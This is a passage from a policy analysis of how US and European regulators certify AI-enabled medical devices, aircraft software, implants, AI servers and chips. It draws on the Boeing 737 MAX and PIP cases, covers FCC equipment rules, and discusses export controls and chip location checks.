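General chatbots are the largest gap. People ask them about chest pain, drug doses and depression, but companies sell them as general assistants, so they currently fall outside the FDA's control. According to a study that MedTech Dive cites, nearly a quarter of people who use large language models have used one for mental health. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

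Medical encyclopedias answer questions about chest pain without an FDA license, which is an argument for leaving general chatbots unregulated too. But a chatbot can also ask about a person's symptoms and then tell them to stay home. The present rule also creates an odd incentive. A company needs FDA authorization if it builds a careful medical chatbot and advertises it for diagnosis, but not if it offers a general chatbot with the same abilities and avoids medical claims. Friedman says most generative AI tools in medicine are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that companies are choosing administrative tasks until the agency makes its requirements clear.

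### Generative AI and the FDA's discussion paper

By September 2026 the FDA had authorized no device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. It has given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review, to a few such products, including tools that draft reports on chest X-rays. Some have also entered a pilot programme called TEMPO, whose participants can collect data from real use without first getting authorization. One of them, Limbic, uses an AI voice to offer cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone. Collecting data from real use may produce better evidence than a laboratory test could, but patients receive the therapy before the FDA has decided whether it works.

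On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about how to regulate these products. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises the main ideas. The FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A program that explains a blood test to a patient would rank low on both, and one that adjusts insulin doses by itself would rank high.

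Software that reads scans gives one of a few answers, so its maker can test it on a few thousand images. A chatbot is harder to test because it can receive any question and answer it in countless ways. The FDA therefore suggests a process similar to the way doctors qualify, with a set of benchmark tests for knowledge, reasoning and safe behaviour followed by a clinical check. In that check, the software might run silently alongside doctors, for example, or talk to actors playing patients.

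The analogy is useful up to a point. An exam works for doctors partly because someone who can diagnose pneumonia in the exam can usually do it on the ward. A language model may do well on an exam because its training data included similar questions, then fail when a patient describes the same illness in slang. This makes the clinical check more important, but it is also harder to design. The agency has asked for advice on how many cases the check should include.

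The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that it has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. She thinks the agency's existing powers cover the ideas about testing before sale, but the ideas about monitoring may require new powers. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for the paper, leaves legal authority an open question. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over software that can do a doctor's job. The FDA has traditionally regulated products and left medical practice to the states, which license doctors.

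The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by how independently a tool acts and how much harm it could cause, but warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay useful products and discourage investment. The Chamber also wants the FDA to keep to the statutory definition of a device, which would exclude general chatbots. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be accountable for their tools' safety and performance. The groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate the tools.

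That argument is sound for a company that trains its own model. But many medical products will run on a general model from a company such as OpenAI or Google, and the device maker may know little about how the supplier trained it. A change control plan is designed for a maker that decides when to retrain the model and can test the result before release, but an update from the supplier could alter a cleared product overnight. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asked how makers should detect and evaluate such changes.

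A contract that fixes the version of the model would solve part of the problem until the supplier retires that version. The FDA has suggested a confidential "master file", in which the supplier would describe its model to the agency without revealing trade secrets to the device maker. Drug regulators already use similar files for ingredients such as the gel in a capsule. However, filing would be voluntary, and a supplier that earns little from medicine may not bother. The FDA could still refuse a device whose maker can't explain the model it uses, but it has no comparable power over the model's supplier.

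## The Boeing 737 MAX and PIP implants, where certifiers depended on makers

The FDA's own staff make the final decision on the AI devices they review, but many product laws leave most of the checking to people the maker pays. That arrangement failed in two well-documented cases. Boeing employees did most of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. A German certifier kept approving the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Neither product used machine learning, and the faults the checkers missed were far easier to understand than those of a neural network.

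### What counts as capture

People often explain such failures as regulatory capture. *Corralling Capture* (Engstrom, 2013) gives the standard definition of capture as policy that serves a regulated industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that industries generally seek out regulation and profit from it, for example because licensing keeps competitors out.

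An agency can also fail because it makes a mistake or has too few engineers. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers diagnose capture too quickly. They cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to adopt the railroads' view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, though Olney was only predicting that it would happen.

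Carpenter and Moss set a demanding test for regulatory capture. A critic must say what the public interest required, and show that the regulator departed from it and that the industry intended and worked for that departure. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they admit that probably no case passes without controversy. The best evidence would be a record showing that officials knew about a danger and gave way because a company asked them to. If the officials never learned of the danger, or had nobody free to examine it, capture is a weaker explanation.

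In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, where regulation does more harm than good, from weak capture, where it still helps but less than it could. Abolishing the rules may make sense under strong capture, but it would remove real protection under weak capture.

### How Boeing employees certify Boeing's designs

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to qualified people outside government. Under its main programme for this, Organization Designation Authorization, a company sets up a unit of its own employees to check designs for the FAA. These employees are supposed to represent the agency, but the company pays their salaries.

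The FAA meant to certify new and safety-critical features itself. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

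### How the FAA overlooked MCAS

The MAX was an update of a plane the FAA first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

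The plane had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. An earlier version on an Air Force tanker used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation.

Boeing expected pilots to notice and correct a false activation, so it did not rate one as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing test pilot took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, and at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about it. The House Committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

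Boeing also had reasons to make MCAS sound routine. In 2013, employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. With 200 firm orders, that requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

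In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful because test pilots had found that the plane handled poorly as it approached a stall at low speed. Engineers extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Within hours of managers approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot who made the request knew about it.

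The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that some certification documents still described the older, weaker MCAS. Separate groups at the FAA received fragments of information about the software. The agency had originally kept approval of the stabiliser's safety analysis for itself, but in December 2016 it delegated that to Boeing too. Certification produced 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the plane, none specifically about MCAS.

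Boeing told the committee that it never hid MCAS. It said its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system to the FAA and described it as new, and that it had told the agency about the wider operating range. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed a good deal. But an official could know that MCAS existed and still have little idea how it had changed. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the pilots could not recover from the dive.

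### Capture, deception or too few engineers

Good evidence supports each explanation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists, and that some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the MAX. The FAA also had very few experts on how pilots interact with automated systems.

The rules were also weak. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, yet the FAA significantly misunderstood MCAS. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

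Deception and weak rules explain the approval of MCAS better than the regulatory capture that the House Committee blames, because the officials who approved the plane did not know what they were accepting. The evidence of capture is stronger in two other cases, the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, where FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing. In an FAA survey, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought that the agency was under too much outside influence and that this affected safety.

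Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, reported that Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. By then everyone involved knew the danger. This looks like weak capture, because Boeing had too much influence over an agency whose certification still prevented many accidents.

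### What Congress changed, and what has happened since

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its main changes address the failures over MCAS:

- Makers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check a maker's assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates work on critical design features.
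- The FAA approves the employees who act on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with their work.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General still doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had made the unit more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against its members through pay and layoff rankings.

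A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. That was a production fault, which design certification would not catch, but it raised similar doubts about the FAA's supervision. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, describes an audit that found weaknesses in how the agency identifies and resolves Boeing's production problems.

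In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million. Among other violations, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The 2020 law was meant to stop this kind of pressure. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some final airworthiness certificates for individual planes. Boeing and FAA inspectors issue them in alternate weeks, so the FAA can compare Boeing's findings with its own.

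### How PIP deceived its certifier

Palmer and Campbell (2017) note in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that breast implants belong to Class III, the highest risk class in European law. PIP therefore needed a notified body and hired TÜV Rheinland, which examined the design file and audited the quality system. The file described approved medical silicone, but PIP used a cheaper industrial gel in most of its implants and hid the gel when auditors came.

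French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A British review found that the implants ruptured about twice as often as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. A French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In a hypothetical case, a factory that makes 100,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each needs 30 tonnes of gel. An auditor who found invoices for only 10 tonnes of approved gel could tell that something was wrong without testing any implants.

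The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) explains why Schmitt had difficulty with her claim against TÜV Rheinland. Notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They had to act only once evidence suggested that a device might not comply. The court agreed that their work exists to protect patients, but left liability to national law.

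Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. In France, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it. An appeal court reversed that ruling, but France's highest court revived the claims in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021.

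Under the German result, a certifier has little to lose from a shallow audit. But if certifiers had to pay for every hidden fraud, they might raise their fees sharply or refuse unfamiliar products. Making them liable for skipping cheap, obvious checks, such as comparing a maker's purchases with its output, seems a sensible compromise.

### What stricter European rules cost

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which took full effect in May 2021, requires notified bodies to carry out the checks that TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make. They must visit makers without notice at least once every five years, test samples, and rotate their auditors. Experts from the Commission and other member states help assess the notified bodies.

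Many certifiers left the market or waited a long time for approval under the new rules. Only about 20 had qualified when the regulation took effect. By October 2022 makers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. Doctors warned that companies would abandon products with few buyers, such as catheters for babies' hearts. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk.

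Bad regulation also harms patients who cannot get a catheter, so these delays count against the reform. But much of the delay came from making every existing device go through the new system at once. Surprise visits and sample tests need not take long, and a government could introduce them for a new class of products, such as humanoid robots, before a backlog builds up.

### The case for delegation

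Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not recommend ending the practice. It argued that delegation gives authorities access to a pool of expertise, and that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the authority stays involved. An agency that tried to match Boeing's knowledge of every component would need thousands more engineers, and many would have to come from Boeing.

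The overall airline safety record is also very good. According to the review, there was about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, and one passenger death on U.S. airlines in more than a decade.

Aviation's safety record owes a lot to monitoring after approval. Independent investigators examine every major crash and publish their findings, and pilots report lesser problems. Product laws for home robots create no comparable system, so a weak review could go undetected for much longer than it did with the MAX.

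### Which conditions hold for learned software

Makers also pay the notified bodies that will assess learned safety functions in machinery, including TÜV Rheinland. Makers' freedom to choose their notified body may matter more than the fee, because a robot maker can look for a more accommodating one. Makers' fees fund part of the FDA's device reviews too, but a company that dislikes the FDA's questions cannot take its application to a rival. The danger at the FCC is different because the departments that grant exemptions have more discretion than the certifiers.

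The gap in expertise between certifiers and makers is probably wider for AI than it was at Boeing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed its early ideas on certifying neural networks with Daedalean, a Swiss company that wanted to sell them for aircraft. This was a reasonable way for officials to learn, but it also gave a likely applicant influence over the test it would have to pass.

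EASA set out its answer, "learning assurance", in a 2024 concept paper. A maker must define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that its data cover them, keep test data separate from training data, and provide evidence that the network performs well on cases that were not in its training data. The guidance excludes systems that keep learning in service. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

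These requirements would make it harder to present a major change as a minor one. With MCAS, an alert reviewer could have seen that the maximum stabiliser movement had risen fourfold. Retraining can change millions of weights at once, and a reviewer cannot tell from any of them whether the robot has become more dangerous. The maker may honestly describe the update as the same function with better performance, so a certifier needs to repeat the tests after retraining instead of relying on that description.

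Copies of software are also cheaper to test and compare than aircraft or implants. A certifier could run a robot's camera network on 10,000 images that the maker has never seen. A network that misses one person in every 1,000 should produce about ten misses. The certifier could also keep a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and compare it with fingerprints taken from robots bought in shops, which would expose a substitution like PIP's within minutes. Volkswagen's diesel software recognised emissions tests, which is a reason to add trials in ordinary kitchens. The certifier would have to own the hidden images and choose the kitchens itself, because a maker that supplied either could train its network to pass.

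## AI chips and servers

Companies train and run the largest AI models in data centers rather than in robots or cars. The FCC's rules also cover the hardware there, because every fast digital circuit emits some radio noise. The agency therefore already has some control over which new AI servers companies can sell in the United States, though for most servers it only limits that noise.

### Servers as sources of radio noise

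The FCC calls a server an unintentional radiator because it generates radio energy only for its own circuits, unlike a Wi-Fi router, which transmits on purpose. A server is also a "digital device" under eCFR's *Definitions*, which uses the same threshold of 9,000 pulses per second as the FCC's rule on chips from listed companies. An AI processor with a 1.8 GHz clock runs at 200,000 times that rate.

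Digital devices marketed for homes are Class B, and those marketed only for businesses, such as data center servers, are Class A. eCFR's *Equipment authorization of unintentional radiators* lets makers in either class choose between certification and self-declaration. Since self-declaration is cheaper and faster, a server maker has little reason to choose certification. FCC's *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2017) introduced the current form of self-declaration, replacing two older procedures.

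The main test measures radio field strength at a set distance from the machine. The table combines the home limits in eCFR's *Radiated emission limits* with the business limits in National Research Council Canada's *47 CFR 15.109*, a copy of the same rule. Field strength falls roughly in proportion to distance, so the last column multiplies the business limit by 10/3 to make it comparable to the home limit.

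| Frequency (MHz) | Home limit at 3 m (microvolts per metre) | Business limit at 10 m | Business limit converted to 3 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30–88 | 100 | 90 | 300 |
| 88–216 | 150 | 150 | 500 |
| 216–960 | 200 | 210 | 700 |
| Above 960 | 500 | 300 | 1,000 |

A server is allowed to produce a field two to three and a half times as strong as a home computer's. This is sensible, since servers are rarely near televisions that they could interfere with. But the limits are the same whether the server trains a frontier model or stores photos.

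### Which parts need authorization

A data center buys many parts separately, and the FCC's rules for each one depend on what it is and who buys it. The FCC defined its categories of parts long before anyone sold AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the computation in training a model. The closest match is a clause on plug-in boards that increase a computer's processing speed, which gives "turbo" cards as an example.

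| Product | What the FCC's rules require |
| --- | --- |
| Complete server | Self-declaration, or certification if the maker prefers |
| Accelerator card sold to a data center | Probably the same, as a peripheral device |
| Accelerator card sold to a server maker | Nothing yet; the server maker must get the finished server authorized |
| Server processor board sold without a case or power supply | Exempt from the technical standards until someone sells it as part of a system |
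| Plug-in optical transceiver sold to a data center | Probably self-declaration, as a device that connects a computer to a cable |

Other exemptions depend on how the customer uses the device. A digital device used only as an electronic control system in an industrial plant needs no authorization, according to the rule reproduced by FindLaw. A factory computer that runs a neural network to control a production line could qualify.

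Under the eCFR text, the Covered List's ban overrides these exemptions and also applies to self-declared equipment. An exempt processor board could therefore become illegal to import if it were added to the list, even though the FCC had never required it to be tested.

### What it would take to list a data center product

In the proceeding that led to the FCC's July 2026 order, commenter Chris McGuire asked the agency to list the Chinese chipmakers that Congress had barred from government supply chains in a 2023 defense law. The FCC replied that it had no authority to add them on its own initiative. It said it would refuse any device containing their chips if one of the sources named in the statute made a determination about those companies' communications equipment.

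The determination would also have to concern communications equipment. Goel and colleagues say that data center hardware containing devices the FCC regulates "could theoretically" go on the list. The legal case is easiest for a network switch or an optical transceiver, which carries users' data and might expose or interrupt it, and harder for an accelerator, which mostly multiplies numbers. The case may be difficult even for a transceiver if it only links two racks of processors inside one building, since Congress was thinking of equipment essential to broadband. The government would probably rely on the statute's broad clause covering equipment that otherwise poses an unacceptable risk. The FCC used that clause in July to defend its rule on chips from listed companies.

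Finally, the government would have to define the banned product. Suppose it listed foreign-produced AI servers and used the 65% domestic-content test that applies to robots. In a hypothetical case, a company in Texas assembles a server from $300,000 of components, with $240,000 of accelerator boards from Taiwan and the rest American. The domestic share is 20%, so the server counts as foreign. If the company also assembles the boards in Texas, using the same Taiwanese chips, the boards may count as domestic components and the share could rise to 100%. The rule would encourage companies to move board assembly to the United States without reducing their dependence on Taiwanese chips.

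A ban like this would hurt American AI companies first, because they depend heavily on chips and servers from Asia. That is probably why the only data center proposal known to be under discussion covers a much smaller part, for which Chinese companies lead the market.

### The reported ban on Chinese optical transceivers

An optical transceiver turns electrical signals into light to send through a fibre cable, and turns incoming light back into electrical signals. A large AI cluster needs huge numbers of them because its processors constantly exchange results while training a model.

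In early August, Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) cited four people who said the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese data center devices. Officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting data centers, and hoped to publish the measure in 2026. The sources stressed that the FCC might still change or abandon it. After the report, shares in three American transceiver makers rose 7% to 18%.

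Arnold & Porter's *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) noted on 2 September that the FCC had announced no such listing. Two weeks later, some headlines suggested that the danger to Chinese suppliers had passed. In *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, Kwon (2026) cited the South China Morning Post's report that the FCC's final equipment rules had left out transceivers. Lee and Cheng (2026) gave the same account in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*.

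The rules the FCC adopted in July concern parts from companies already on the Covered List. A transceiver from one of those companies would fall under them because it contains digital circuits. A ban on all Chinese or all foreign transceivers would need its own determination, so its absence from the July rules is weak evidence about whether it is still coming.

Nobody outside the government knows how broad the ban would be. The trade site I-Connect007 points out that "Chinese" could refer to a company's nationality, its presence on the Covered List or the location of its factory. Arnold & Porter expects a listing to follow the recent pattern and cover every foreign-produced transceiver, including American designs assembled abroad. It expects some to receive Conditional Approval.

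Replacing Chinese suppliers would be difficult. They made about two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers last year, Kwon reports, citing the research firm Counterpoint. The largest, Zhongji Innolight, has about 27% of the data center market, according to Electronics360. In June, the Pentagon added Innolight to its list of companies it believes support China's military, a designation the company disputes. *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American cloud companies might bear the cost of a ban. China has said it will respond if necessary, according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*.

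The case for acting now is that replacing parts becomes much more expensive once they are in every data center. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Reuters that transceivers pose a risk and that the data center supply chain should be secure from the start. Sabotage is plausible because a transceiver with malicious firmware could drop or corrupt traffic during a long training run. Theft seems harder because the module would also need a way to get the stolen data out of the building. Encrypting traffic between machines would protect against theft by any supplier, but it would not stop a module from shutting down.

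The reported ban would also be hard to enforce because it covers only new models, and no central register shows which self-declared models are already on the market. An importer could describe a new transceiver as an existing model, and customs officers would have no official list to check. The FCC's proposal to register self-declared devices would help, but only if it also covered existing models.

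I-Connect007 says the ban might also extend beyond plug-in modules to designs that place the optical parts beside a chip or in the same package. A rule on optics would then limit which switches, and perhaps which AI processors, a data center could buy.

### What an FCC authorization cannot control

Even a broad listing would leave most questions about advanced AI unanswered. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight in each server, contains 12,500 servers. If they are all the same model, one self-declaration covers them all. The FCC doesn't learn how many servers a company bought, whether it connected them, or what it trained on them. Rules on large training runs are usually based on total computation, which can't be measured by testing a single server.

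The FCC also has less control over a device after it is sold, because owners may keep using a model even after the agency stops its sale. If officials decided in 2028 that an accelerator model was dangerous, hundreds of thousands might already be in use.

The FCC's control also does not cover computation abroad. If a Chinese company runs a model on servers in Singapore and offers it to Americans through a website, no server enters the United States, so the FCC has nothing to authorize. The same applies to an American company that rents foreign servers for a training run.

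These limits follow from the job Congress gave the agency. But they mean that a ban on foreign transceivers could make American data centers more secure without making the models inside them any safer, because where a transceiver is made doesn't affect whether a model helps someone design a weapon.

### Export licences and location checks

The US government's main tool for controlling AI chips is the Commerce Department's export rules, which govern which chips can leave for China and other countries. The FCC instead controls what enters the American market.

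The export rules, unlike the FCC's limits, depend on a chip's computing performance. One measure multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800 that the department set in October 2023.

The policy has changed repeatedly since then. The department had presumed refusal of licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China, but in January 2026 it began to consider them case by case. Its conditions included independent testing in the United States to confirm the chips' performance. Testing performance suits AI hardware much better than measuring radio noise, although it still does not show what a customer will train.

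A licence also does little once a smuggler has moved a chip from an approved country to a forbidden one. The Chip Security Act, as Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that a chip had gone to the wrong place or been tampered with.

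One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs the reply with a secret key. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in fibre. If a reply reaches a server in Singapore 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 km away. Beijing is roughly 4,500 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 45 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer, as long as nobody has copied its key.

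This would give officials information after sale, which the FCC's system mostly lacks. It would not reveal whether a customer in China was using a chip in Singapore over the internet. The mechanism would also need careful design, because a flaw could give attackers a new way into the chip.

### China's questions about Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in advanced chips, and claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued that kill switches would help hackers.

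The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. It also had another reason to discourage purchases, since China wants its companies to buy processors from domestic suppliers such as Huawei. American officials face the same suspicion when they ban foreign robots without testing them and then ask manufacturers to build factories in the United States.

China's concern had some basis. Members of Congress had openly proposed that American chips report their location, and a buyer could reasonably wonder what else such a chip might do. The American drone determination relies on similar reasoning about manufacturers that answer to a foreign government.

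An independent laboratory that both sides accepted could settle part of the dispute by checking a chip's firmware and watching its network traffic, though it could not rule out a hidden circuit among billions of transistors. The Chip Security Act would make agreement harder, because a chip that complied with it would contain part of what the Chinese regulator had accused Nvidia of hiding.
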